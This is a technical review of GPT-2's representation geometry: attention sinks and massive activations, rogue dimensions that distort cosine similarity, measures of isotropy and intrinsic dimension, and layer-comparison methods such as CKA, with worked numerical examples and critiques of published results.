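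Kaul and colleagues tested their explanation by training two GPT-2 models that differed only in the softmax. One had the usual version and the other had an extra 1 in the denominator, which lets a head's weights sum to less than 1:

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The first position received 46% of attention with the usual softmax and 4% with the modified one, and the models performed equally well. In another model, the first ten tokens could attend to each other in both directions, so the first position was no longer the only one visible to every token, and the fifth token became the attention sink instead.

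Sun, Chen and colleagues propose that the sink supplies a constant. Because the first position's vector is nearly the same for every text, a head that attends to it adds nearly the same vector every time, much like a learned bias. They trained a small GPT-2 in which each head had an extra learned key and value that did not depend on the text. Most attention went to these additions, the massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as a standard one. This account overlaps with the previous one, since a head that adds a constant close to zero does almost nothing.

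The two accounts differ on whether zero is a good enough constant. When Sun, Chen and colleagues fixed the additional keys and values at zero, which is mathematically the same as the extra 1 in the softmax denominator, massive activations still developed. This could mean that heads need a constant other than zero, but at least part of the size of massive activations seems to be a side effect of how Adam, the usual optimiser, adjusts weights. In a GPT-2 with 130 million parameters, Kaul and colleagues found that the changed softmax reduced the largest value at the first position from about 7,000 to 1,100, averaged over layers. Replacing Adam with a modified version as well reduced it to about 320, with no loss in performance.

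A third explanation is that sinks keep tokens from becoming too similar. Each block of attention averages information across positions, and repeated averaging could blur the differences between tokens. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks slow this mixing, and predict stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The prediction about size fits the GPT-2 models that Kaul and colleagues trained. The first position received the most attention in 49% of cases at 60 million parameters and 65% at 1.4 billion, although the amount of training also varied between models.

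Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found less support for the prediction about length in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They trained many variants of a 7-billion-parameter model similar to Meta's Llama. Raising the maximum text length from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens left their measure of how common sinks are at 46%. When they trained the model only on predictions that had at least about 1,000 tokens of context, the measure fell to 13%. They conclude that sinks help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter, which is less useful if the model never has to predict from a short context.

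They also gave each head a gate, a multiplier computed from the current state that can turn down the head's output. Sinks fell to 6%, compared with 41% when the gate had a fixed setting. This is good evidence that sinks let a model switch heads off depending on the text, at least in models of this kind. It fits the softmax explanation better than the idea that heads mainly need a fixed bias.

### Does the sink need massive activations?

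In the released GPT-2 Small, the extreme coordinates clearly strengthen the sink, since attention to the first position fell by a third when Ran-Milo and colleagues zeroed the key weights for those coordinates. Models can learn sinks without massive activations and vice versa, although *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) claims more generally that massive activations cause sinks. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalisation in their model, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, but the measure of sinks fell only from 46% to 42%. Training without short contexts produced far fewer sinks but a largest activation of 38,470.

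Dial separated the first position's large values from the attention it receives, using a model with GPT-2's design. After each block, he replaced the state at the first position with a learned vector, so the MLPs no longer needed to produce that state. Its values stayed between −3 and 3, yet later tokens still gave the first position substantial attention. Small values can be enough to attract attention because LayerNorm rescales the state before the attention heads use it.

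The other parts of the circuit aren't necessary for attention sinks either. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models develop sinks without query biases, without MLPs or without position embeddings.

### What one vector does to a layer's averages

The first position can distort almost any number that averages over tokens. Suppose a text has four tokens, with these states after some middle block:

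| Position | State | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3000, 0, 0) | 3,000 |
| 2 | (0, 60, 80) | 100 |
| 3 | (0, 80, 60) | 100 |
| 4 | (0, 100, 0) | 100 |

Including the first position raises the mean norm from 100 to 825. The three ordinary tokens have cosine similarities of 0.96, 0.6 and 0.8 with each other, a mean of 0.79. The first token is perpendicular to all three, so its cosine similarity with each is 0, and including these pairs halves the mean to 0.39.

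The mean norm across all positions can even fall from one layer to the next when most of the vectors grow. This can happen at the end of the network, where massive activations largely disappear while the vectors at ordinary positions keep growing. Suppose the first position's vector has norm 3,000 before the last block and three ordinary vectors each have norm 100. If the block brings all four norms to 200, the mean falls from 825 to 200, although three of the four vectors doubled in norm.

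Mean pooling causes a different error, because including the first position can make opposite texts look almost identical. If a second text had the same first vector, but its other three vectors pointed in exactly the opposite directions to those in the table, the averages of the two texts would have a cosine similarity of −1 without the first position and 0.98 with it.

Longer texts reduce only some of these problems. With 1,023 ordinary tokens of norm 100, the first position raises the mean norm only from 100 to 103. It still accounts for 47% of the sum of squared norms, so it can dominate the results of methods based on squared distances, such as the one used for the 2019 plots. Normalising every vector to the same length doesn't solve the problem either, because the first vector still points in an unusual direction.

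The simplest remedy is to leave out the first position, or at least report it separately. If the first word of the text matters, researchers can put a start token in front of it, as TransformerLens does by default, and discard that token's states. According to the library's tutorial, this token often makes GPT-2's behaviour more stable, even though GPT-2 was not trained with one. Neither remedy deals with rogue dimensions, the coordinates that have large values at ordinary positions too.

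## Do token vectors become more alike, and more dependent on context?

Measured by cosine similarity, GPT-2 Small's token vectors point in increasingly similar directions in the last layers, until almost any two words look alike. By the same measure, a word's vector also seems to become almost entirely dependent on its context. Both results come mostly from a few "rogue dimensions", whose values are large enough to outweigh the other coordinates in the similarity calculation.

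### The 2019 measurements

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) studied how a word's vector varies between sentences in GPT-2 Small and two other models. The sentences came from public tests of semantic similarity, in which the same words recur in different contexts. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a panda dog running on the road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. If a model's vectors didn't depend on context, "dog" would have the same vector in both sentences. The study used only words that appeared in at least five different contexts, and defined three measures.

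**Self-similarity** is the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in $n$ contexts:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq j}\cos(x_j, x_k)$$

**Intra-sentence similarity** is the average cosine similarity between each word's vector in a sentence and the mean of those vectors, $\bar{s}$:

$$\mathrm{IntraSim}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\cos(\bar{s}, x_i)$$

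**Maximum explainable variance** is the share of the variation in a word's vectors that lies along a single direction, their first principal component. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the matrix that has these vectors as its columns, it is

$$\mathrm{MEV}(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

A value near 1 would mean that one fixed vector could stand in for the word in every context.

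These measures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If vectors are isotropic, meaning spread evenly in all directions, random pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0, and a self-similarity of 0.95 means context hardly changes a word's vector. But if random words average 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means a word's own vectors are less alike than those of random words. Ethayarajh therefore measured anisotropy, the average cosine similarity of random words in each layer, and subtracted it from the first two measures. For the third, the baseline was the share of variation that one direction explains among random words.

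In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random pairs of token vectors was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. Layer 0 is the embeddings here, so the layer numbers match our state numbers. Adjusted self-similarity fell with depth and almost reached 0 in the last layer, which Ethayarajh interpreted as nearly complete dependence on context. Words such as "the" and "of" were among the most variable despite having few meanings, so the variety of a word's contexts seemed to matter more than its number of senses. Adjusted intra-sentence similarity was close to 0 in most layers, and a single direction explained less than 5% of a word's variation after the adjustment.

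Subtracting the baseline makes part of the fall towards 0 in the last layer inevitable, because a cosine can't exceed 1 and so adjusted self-similarity can't exceed 1 minus the baseline. With a baseline of 0.99, a word with exactly the same vector in every context would score 0.01. The fall therefore can't show that the vectors had become specific to their contexts.

The intra-sentence measure compares each word's vector with the sentence mean, but in GPT-2's middle layers the first token's vector is so long that it largely determines the mean's direction. Unless Ethayarajh excluded the first token, which the paper doesn't mention, the measure mostly compared each word with that token.

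The third measure is also puzzling. For vectors of equal length, the formula can't give less than their average cosine. Yet Ethayarajh reports an unadjusted value of only about 30% for layers 2 to 11, where even unrelated words have an average cosine of about 0.6. My best guess is that the calculation measured variation around the mean vector, which the printed formula does not subtract.

### How one coordinate can dominate

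Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split cosine similarity into one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{768} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Each term is one coordinate's contribution to the pair's cosine similarity. Averaging the terms over many random pairs gives 768 numbers that sum to the layer's anisotropy. If the vectors tended to point in a common direction spread evenly over all the coordinates, these contributions would be similar in size.

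A small example shows what happens when they are not. Take three vectors:

- $u$ = (10, 3, 1)
- $v$ = (10, −1, 3)
- $w$ = (2, 3, 1)

$u$ and $v$ are perpendicular in their last two coordinates, while $u$ and $w$ are identical there. But $u$ and $v$ look more alike by cosine similarity, with a value of 100/110, or 0.91, compared with 0.76 for $u$ and $w$. The 0.91 comes entirely from the first coordinate.

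Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine similarity between token vectors in GPT-2 Small. They used 500,000 random pairs of vectors from 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, split into inputs of 128 tokens. They then removed the coordinates with the largest contributions and correlated the new cosine similarities with the original ones. The square of this correlation, r², is the share of the variation in the original similarities that the remaining coordinates can account for.

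| Layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 5% | 16% | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.626 | 32% | 64% | 0.888 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 30% | 72% | 0.775 |
| 8 | 0.461 | 38% | 67% | 0.797 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 33% | 79% | 0.428 |
| 11 | 0.640 | 28% | 81% | 0.352 |
| 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.232 |

In layer 12, the average cosine similarity between token vectors is 0.885. One coordinate contributes 76% of that average, and three contribute nearly all of it. The top coordinate mainly raises every pair's similarity by a similar amount, since the similarities with and without it are still closely correlated (r² = 0.819). Removing the top three lowers r² to 0.232, so the pairs that look most similar are largely different. In layers 1 to 8, three coordinates also contribute most of the average, but the others determine most of the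 differences between pairs.

The last column is uncertain because the published values for removing three coordinates and for removing five are identical to three decimals in all four transformers tested. One set is presumably a copying error, so the 0.232 could be the value for removing either three or five.

The figures for layer 12 probably also include the effect of the final LayerNorm, because Timkey and van Schijndel used Hugging Face's list of states. LayerNorm's learned weights may partly explain why three coordinates have nearly equal shares in layer 11 but a single one dominates in layer 12.

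The long vector at the first position doesn't cause the high averages. Pairs of tokens from later positions still had a mean cosine of 0.62 in layers 2 to 11. The mean for pairs of first tokens was above 0.99, as we would expect from their nearly constant state.

### Do the predictions depend on these coordinates?

High cosine similarity between token vectors matters less if GPT-2 doesn't rely on the coordinates that produce it. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much GPT-2's predictions changed, using the average KL divergence over 10,000 predictions. They then compared each coordinate's share of the total effect with its share of cosine similarity. In layer 12, the three coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had a negligible share of the effect on predictions.

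This is possible because softmax probabilities don't change when all logits rise equally. After the final LayerNorm, a coordinate can affect the prediction only by adding its value, times an unembedding weight, to each token's logit. If the value is 100 and the weight is 0.2 for every token, all logits rise by 20 and no probability changes. Timkey and van Schijndel did not check whether GPT-2's weights have this pattern, but a similar one would explain their result.

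The result doesn't hold in the middle of the network, where the extreme coordinates at the first position strengthen the attention sink. The ablation method also works best at the end of the network. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a coordinate by setting its LayerNorm weight and bias to zero. In earlier layers, this would remove the coordinate from the next sublayer's input but leave it in the residual stream.

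### What standardising reveals

The simplest remedy is to standardise each coordinate, by subtracting its mean $\mu_i$ over a large sample of tokens and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose the means in the example above are (10, 0, 0) and the standard deviations are (4, 2, 2). Then $u$ becomes (0, 1.5, 0.5), $v$ becomes (0, −0.5, 1.5) and $w$ becomes (−2, 1.5, 0.5). The cosine of $u$ and $v$ falls from 0.91 to 0, and the cosine of $u$ and $w$ is 0.62, so the related pair is now the more similar one.

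To see whether standardising the vectors also makes GPT-2's similarities more meaningful, Timkey and van Schijndel compared them with human ratings of 4,577 pairs of words. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences. In the final layer, similarities between the original vectors matched the ratings poorly. Standardising improved the match across the layers, and the later layers then did about as well as the middle ones or better. So the last layers still contain information about word meaning that raw cosine similarity measures poorly.

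Subtracting the mean was not enough in GPT-2's last layer, because the rogue coordinates also vary widely from token to token. Removing the first seven principal components did not help there either. Replacing each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector helped, though usually less than standardising.

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, got a similar improvement on whole sentences. Removing a few dominant directions raised the correlation between GPT-2's scores and human ratings from 0.25 to 0.56 on one standard test of sentence similarity. The correlation reached 0.62 when they first sorted the vectors into clusters and then removed each cluster's own dominant directions.

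Rogue coordinates may also explain much of a poor result that Ethayarajh reported for GPT-2. He reduced each word's vectors to their first principal component and tested it as a fixed word vector. On a common test of word similarity, GPT-2's vectors scored 0.174 for layer 1 and 0.140 for layer 12, below the 0.194 of GloVe, an older method that gives each word one vector. Ethayarajh suggested that GPT-2's vectors depended too much on context to make good fixed ones. But rogue coordinates would show up most in a word's first principal component.

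### Which of the 2019 conclusions survive?

In an appendix, Timkey and van Schijndel repeated three of Ethayarajh's measurements, both on the full vectors and without the five coordinates that contribute most to cosine similarity. Removing the largest contributors was certain to lower the average similarity, but the size of the changes is surprising because 763 of the 768 coordinates remained.

The sharp rise in anisotropy at the end of the network comes from very few coordinates, so the claim that all words crowd into a narrow cone in the late layers is not true of the whole space. Without the top five coordinates, anisotropy was about the same from layer to layer. Timkey and van Schijndel say it never exceeded 0.25 in any layer of any model, but that can't be right for GPT-2's layer 0. The average cosine there is 0.484, and the top five coordinates contribute at most 26% of it, which leaves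 at least 0.36. The embeddings do seem to share a direction that involves many coordinates.

After the removal, words had consistently high self-similarity in every layer, so the claim that a word's vectors in the last layer are hardly more alike than those of random words also fails. Context changes the vectors, but it seems to add to the word's identity instead of replacing it. It is harder to say how much context-dependence still increases from one layer to the next, and I would not take the steepness of the 2019 curve as evidence.

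Ethayarajh's finding that words in the same sentence are no more alike in GPT-2 than random words also looks wrong. Without the five coordinates, intra-sentence similarity rose steadily with depth. This fits the suspicion that the first position had distorted the measure, because a few extreme coordinates make that position's vector long.

The appendix did not retest the findings about maximum explainable variance or the variability of words like "the", so both could still hold. The second is plausible even without a retest, because such words occur in nearly every kind of sentence.

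Raw vectors in the last layer are highly similar only in the two smaller sizes of GPT-2. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, measured the average cosine similarity between tokens of the same text in all four sizes. It was 0.90 in Small and 0.75 in Medium, but only 0.30 in Large and 0.28 in XL. Of the 38 models they tested, in 16 languages, the English GPT-2 Small and Medium were the only two with clear anisotropy. They did not find out why. Ethayarajh and most later researchers measured GPT-2 Small, which made the high similarity look like a general property of language models.

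### Isotropy depends on the definition

Average cosine similarity is a questionable measure of isotropy. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) point out in *IsoScore* that isotropy strictly means only how evenly vectors vary around their mean, while the average cosine depends heavily on where that mean is. In GPT-2 the mean is far from zero, with coordinates between −32 and 198. Subtracting the mean brings the average cosine close to 0 for almost any set of vectors. For example, equal numbers of points at −1 and 1 on a line have an average cosine of about 0, although they vary in only one dimension.

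Their alternative estimates how many dimensions the vectors use evenly. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component and $n$ is the width of the model, their procedure reduces to

$$k = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

The score is 1 when vectors spread evenly over all dimensions and 0 when they lie along a line. GPT-2 Small scored close to 0 in its layers, equivalent to about one dimension. So by this measure its vectors are extremely anisotropic, but they don't become significantly more so from early to late layers.

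Rogue dimensions can still distort IsoScore, though. If 767 directions had a variance of 1 and the last had a variance of 10,000, $k$ would be 1.16, even though the 767 directions vary equally. A score near 0 therefore doesn't mean that most of GPT-2's space is unused.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argued that the vectors of models such as BERT, Google's 2018 language model, form isolated clusters and are isotropic within each cluster. To test this, they subtracted each cluster's mean and measured cosine similarity again. The objection about the mean applies here too, because subtracting a cluster's mean pushes its average cosine similarity towards 0 however unevenly its vectors are spread.

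Rajaee and Pilehvar repeated the test with a measure that does not use cosines, on which 1 means perfect isotropy. With 20 centred clusters, BERT scored 0.26 but GPT-2 only 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. In their plot of GPT-2's centred clusters, the vectors are strung out around a horizontal line, which shows why cosine similarity could miss the unevenness. The size of GPT-2's score deserves little weight, because the measure adds up exponentials of the vectors' coordinates along different directions, so a vector that reaches 100 further in one direction can change the result by a factor of 10⁴³. GPT-2's vectors may well form clusters, but nobody has shown that the vectors spread evenly within each cluster.

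Rajaee and Pilehvar found that many of the clusters consist of punctuation or words like "the", rather than words with the same meaning, and that grammar strongly affects where a verb lies. In GPT-2, two uses of a verb in the same tense but with different meanings were on average 48.2 apart, while two uses with the same meaning but in different tenses were 50.9 apart. Removing the dominant directions cut both distances to about 9.5 and almost eliminated the difference between them.

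### How many dimensions does the cloud have?

The intrinsic dimension of a layer's states is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to tell nearby states apart. A curved sheet of paper in three-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of 2, because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. Intrinsic dimension differs from isotropy. A long, thin sheet is less isotropic than a square one, but both have dimension 2.

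Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface, the number within a distance $r$ grows like $r^d$. Doubling the number of neighbours means multiplying the distance by about $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions. Cheng and colleagues compared each point's distances to its $k$-th and $2k$-th nearest neighbours, found the $d$ that best fitted these ratios, and checked that it stayed stable for different values of $k$.

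The five models tested did not include GPT-2. They had 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Each text was 20 words or punctuation marks long, and only its last token's state was used. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below the width. In four of the models, it rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, Meta's OPT, the peak came between layers 17 and 23. A smaller peak usually followed near the last layer.

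The peak seems to reflect language processing. It was much lower when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, and it emerged during training in Pythia, the only model they tracked that way. Classifiers also began to do reasonably well on tests of grammar and meaning at roughly the same depth. GPT-2 Small may have a similar peak, but this is a guess because it has only 12 blocks and about a fiftieth as many parameters as these models.

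The notion of intrinsic dimension also assumes that the vectors lie on something like a smooth surface. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) challenges this assumption for the input embeddings of four models, including GPT-2. It tests only the vectors that enter the network, so it provides no direct evidence about later states.

### Pictures of GPT-2's states

Researchers can draw such clouds with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the vectors onto the few directions along which they vary most. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) applied PCA to 128 passages of 1,024 tokens from old books. They name the model as GPT-2 Large but number its blocks from 0 to 11. Large has 36 blocks and Small has 12, so they may have used Small.

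They left out the first position and plotted the attention and MLP outputs of blocks 3 to 9 before the model adds them to the residual stream. The attention outputs from many blocks occupied one region, and the MLP outputs occupied another. The separation remained when they scaled all vectors to the same length. It also appeared with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together and can follow curved shapes.

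This shows that the outputs of the two kinds of sublayer tend to point in different directions, but not that they carry different kinds of information. For the PCA plots, Ning and colleagues averaged over passages and did not subtract the overall mean. If every attention sublayer added one constant vector and every MLP added another, the plots could show two regions even if the parts that depend on the text overlapped completely. The UMAP plots used individual vectors, so they are stronger evidence that the outputs separate, but constant offsets could cause that separation too.

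The other clear pattern reflects each token's position. GPT-2's 1,024 position embeddings form a kind of helix, as Adam Scherlis and Adam Yedidia had described in earlier blog posts. Ning and colleagues averaged the states of the middle blocks over passages and blocks, which removes most of what is specific to any text, and still found this winding curve. It appeared in every pairing of the first six principal components, so it bends through at least six dimensions. The position signal that GPT-2 adds before block 1 thus remains visible well into the network, and two tokens' vectors can be alike partly because the tokens are close together in the text.

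## How are two layers compared, and what do the comparisons show?

To compare two layers, researchers run the same text through GPT-2, record the states after each of the two layers and calculate how similar the two sets are. Neighbouring layers are nearly always very similar. This similarity is weak evidence about how much computation a block does, because each block adds its output to what is already in the residual stream.

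### The main measures

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between a token's hidden states before and after a block. It ignores the vectors' lengths, and a few dimensions with unusually large values can dominate it. It also assumes that each coordinate means the same thing in both layers, which is reasonable within one model's residual stream but not between two separately trained models.

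The other measures compare many tokens at once. Let $X$ be a matrix of states after one layer, with one row per token, and $Y$ the matrix for the same tokens after another layer. Most of these measures first subtract each column's mean, so if a block adds the same vector to every token, that vector doesn't affect the score.

Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings $X$ closest to $Y$. In the notation of *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026), it minimises $\lVert XR - Y\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared differences between $XR$ and $Y$. A linear fit minimises the same sum but allows $R$ to be any matrix, so it can also stretch or flatten directions.

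Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each layer so that the tokens' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and repeats this until no dimensions are left. The score is the average correlation. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, a direction along which the states barely vary counts as much as the one along which they vary most. Two variants are meant to correct this. SVCCA drops the smallest principal components before applying CCA, and PWCCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity.

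Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, measures how similar every pair of tokens is within each layer, then correlates the two layers' lists of similarities, without matching directions between the layers. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related. According to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), RSA compares distances between pairs, while CKA compares dot products.

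The table lists which changes to one layer's states leave each score the same.

| Measure | Rescaling all states | Rotating all states | Stretching some directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the same token | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Procrustes (scaled version) | Same | Same | Changes |
| RSA | Same | Same | Changes |
| CKA | Same | Same | Changes |
| PWCCA | Same | Can change | Can change |
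| SVCCA | Same | Same | Same, if it keeps the same components |
| CCA | Same | Same | Same |
| Linear fit | Same | Same | Same, but only for the layer that makes the prediction |

A measure can ignore too many differences between layers. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that a score unaffected by any invertible linear change is useless when the states have at least as many coordinates as there are tokens. CCA is such a score, so with 500 tokens and GPT-2 Small's 768 coordinates, it would find perfect correlations between almost any two layers.

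Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA and compared it with other measures on ten copies of a small image network, each trained from different random weights. They used each measure to match every layer of one copy to the same layer in another. CKA gave the correct match 99.3% of the time, a linear fit 45.4%, SVCCA at most 15.1% and PWCCA 11.1%. This result helped make CKA the standard choice, but it doesn't fully apply to GPT-2, because all the measures gave usable results when the researchers repeated the test on transformers.

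The case for ignoring rotations is weaker when comparing layers within a single model. Two separately trained networks can hold the same information in differently arranged coordinates, so a useful measure should treat them as alike. But the blocks of GPT-2 read fixed directions of a shared stream. If one block rotated every state, later blocks would receive quite different inputs, yet CKA between the states before and after the rotation would still be 1.

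### CKA on four tokens

The formula for CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

where $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ contain the dot products between all pairs of tokens in each layer. The right-hand side is simply the cosine similarity of these two tables. Suppose four tokens have states with a single coordinate, and block 2 adds 1 to two of them and subtracts 1 from the others:

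| Token | State 1 | Centred | Update | State 2 | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 11 | 1 | −1 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 9 | −1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 9 | −1 | −1 | 8 | −2 |

1. Multiply the centred values for every pair of tokens. $K$ has a 1 wherever both tokens are in {A, B} or both are in {C, D}, and a −1 everywhere else. $L$ has a 4 for A with itself and for D with itself, a −4 for A with D (in both orders), and zeros elsewhere.
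2. Multiply the matching entries of $K$ and $L$ and add them up. The four non-zero products are all 4, so the sum is 16.
3. Divide by the lengths of the two tables. $K$ has sixteen entries of size 1 and a length of 4. $L$ has four entries of size 4 and a length of 8. The CKA is 16/32 = 0.5.

Block 2's update is uncorrelated with state 1, so everything it added is new, yet states 1 and 2 still have a CKA of 0.5. If block 3 adds another uncorrelated update, (1, −1, −1, 1), the centred state 3 is (3, −1, −1, −1). Its CKA is 2/3 with state 2 and 1/3 with state 1.

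### How much similarity accumulation alone produces

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) showed the rule behind these fractions in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. If every block adds an uncorrelated update with the same pattern of variation, the CKA of states $l$ and $m$ is $l/m$, where $l$ is the earlier state. States 11 and 12 of a 12-block model would then score 0.92, even though block 12's update is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The last two states of a 48-block model would score 0.98.

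The rule assumes that the updates vary along the same directions. If each block's updates varied along their own directions, the same calculation would give $\sqrt{l/m}$, or 0.96 for states 11 and 12.

GPT-2's updates vary in size, so it needs a different baseline. Heimersheim and Turner found that norms in GPT-2 XL grow by about 4.5% per block. If unrelated updates caused this growth and the spread between tokens grew at the same rate, neighbouring states would have a CKA of 1/1.045², or 0.92, and states ten blocks apart would have a CKA of 0.41. In GPT-2 Small, where norms grow by an average of 21% per block, the CKA of neighbouring states would be only about 0.68. The further a measured similarity is from this kind of baseline, the more informative it is.

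### Nearly linear steps

High scores between neighbours led Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, to a striking claim. They measured how well a single matrix could turn the states of one layer into those of the next:

$$\text{linearity} = 1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde{X}A - \tilde{Y}\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$ are the centred states, scaled so that the squared entries of each matrix sum to 1. The score was close to 1 in every model tested, with a reported summary value of 0.99.

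A block can be highly nonlinear and still get this score. Suppose its update is perpendicular to the state, a tenth as long, and impossible to predict with any matrix. The best $A$ then copies the old state and leaves out the update, which makes up only 1% of the new state's squared length, so the score is 0.99. If the update were 30% as long as the state, the score would be 0.92.

Razzhigaev and colleagues partly recognised this. They pointed to the small size of the updates as one cause, and repeated the measurement after subtracting the previous state, so that the matrix predicted only the update. The scores fell significantly, so the blocks are much more nonlinear than the 0.99 score makes them appear. Fine-tuning made the updates somewhat more linear, raising their scores in GPT-2 Small, Large and XL by 0.004 to 0.092, depending on the model and task.

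A training experiment from the same paper is further evidence that similar layers are not necessarily simple. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with a penalty that pushed the states of neighbouring layers towards a cosine similarity of 1. The linearity scores fell, and the 650-million-parameter model's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1. The researchers suggest that the model made up for the forced similarity with more nonlinear processing, but they did not test this explanation.

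### The similarity map of GPT-2 XL

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calculated CKA between all pairs of layers in GPT-2 XL and plotted the scores on a grid. They used texts of up to 512 tokens from The Pile and kept only the last token's state from each, which avoids the extreme vector at the first position. The grid shows squares along its diagonal, each marking a group of neighboring layers that resemble each other more than they resemble layers outside the group. Pythia 2.8B has a similar pattern. Lad and colleagues took the groups as a sign that GPT-2 processes text in stages.

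Lad and colleagues used a corrected version of CKA, and the correction matters a great deal because they processed only 128 texts at a time. For $n$ unrelated random states spread evenly over $p$ dimensions, ordinary CKA is about $p/(n+p)$ instead of 0. Gahtan and colleagues measured 0.093 with 10,000 samples and 1,024 dimensions, which fits this formula. GPT-2 XL's states have 1,600 dimensions, so with 128 texts ordinary CKA would give unrelated states of this kind a score of about 0.93.

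The accumulation of updates alone doesn't easily explain the groups, because unrelated updates of equal or steadily growing size would produce a map that fades smoothly away from the diagonal, without borders. Some layers of GPT-2 XL must therefore change the arrangement of the texts more than their neighbours do. A border could mark the start of a new kind of processing, or a block that writes a very large vector for a few of the texts, so it doesn't show what changed.

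The second possibility has a precedent in image networks. Nguyen and colleagues found similar squares in the maps of large networks and traced them to a few dominant images, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) recount in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. A simple check would be to remove the largest principal components from GPT-2 XL's states and redraw the map.

### How the training task affects the change between layers

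Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, used PWCCA to test whether the pattern of change depends on what a model learns to do. They trained three six-layer transformers with 512 coordinates on the same text and from the same initial weights, but gave each a different task. One predicted the next token, as GPT-2 does, another filled in hidden words, and the third translated. They compared the states of all tokens in 5,000 sentences, which gave more than 100,000 tokens, far more than the 512 coordinates.

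In the translation model, each layer changed the states less than the layer before it, but in the other two models the change did not shrink steadily. Voita and colleagues' explanation is that those two models have to discard information about the input to build a prediction, which requires large changes late in the network. The models' states also differed much more between tasks than between two training runs on the same task, so PWCCA was measuring more than random variation.

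Frequent tokens changed more than rare ones in every layer of the next-token model, although the difference shrank towards the top layers. This agrees with Ethayarajh's finding that words such as "the" vary most between contexts in GPT-2. Part of the difference may come from the method. A group of very frequent tokens contains few different words, so its states differ mainly because of context, and any information a layer adds from the context rearranges them more.

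In a related test, Voita and colleagues stopped the other tokens from attending to a chosen token in one layer and measured how much the other tokens' states changed. Rare tokens had the most influence, and in the next-token model their influence was extreme in every layer. This extreme influence disappeared when 10% of the input tokens were randomly replaced during training, which suggests that the original model relied too heavily on rare tokens.

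### What can push CKA up or down

CKA gives most of its weight to the directions along which states vary most. Suppose the states vary along two directions, with variances of 100 and 10. Deleting the second direction removes 9% of the total variance, but the CKA between the original and the reduced states is still 0.995. CKA depends on the squares of the variances, so the second direction counts for 1% as much as the first.

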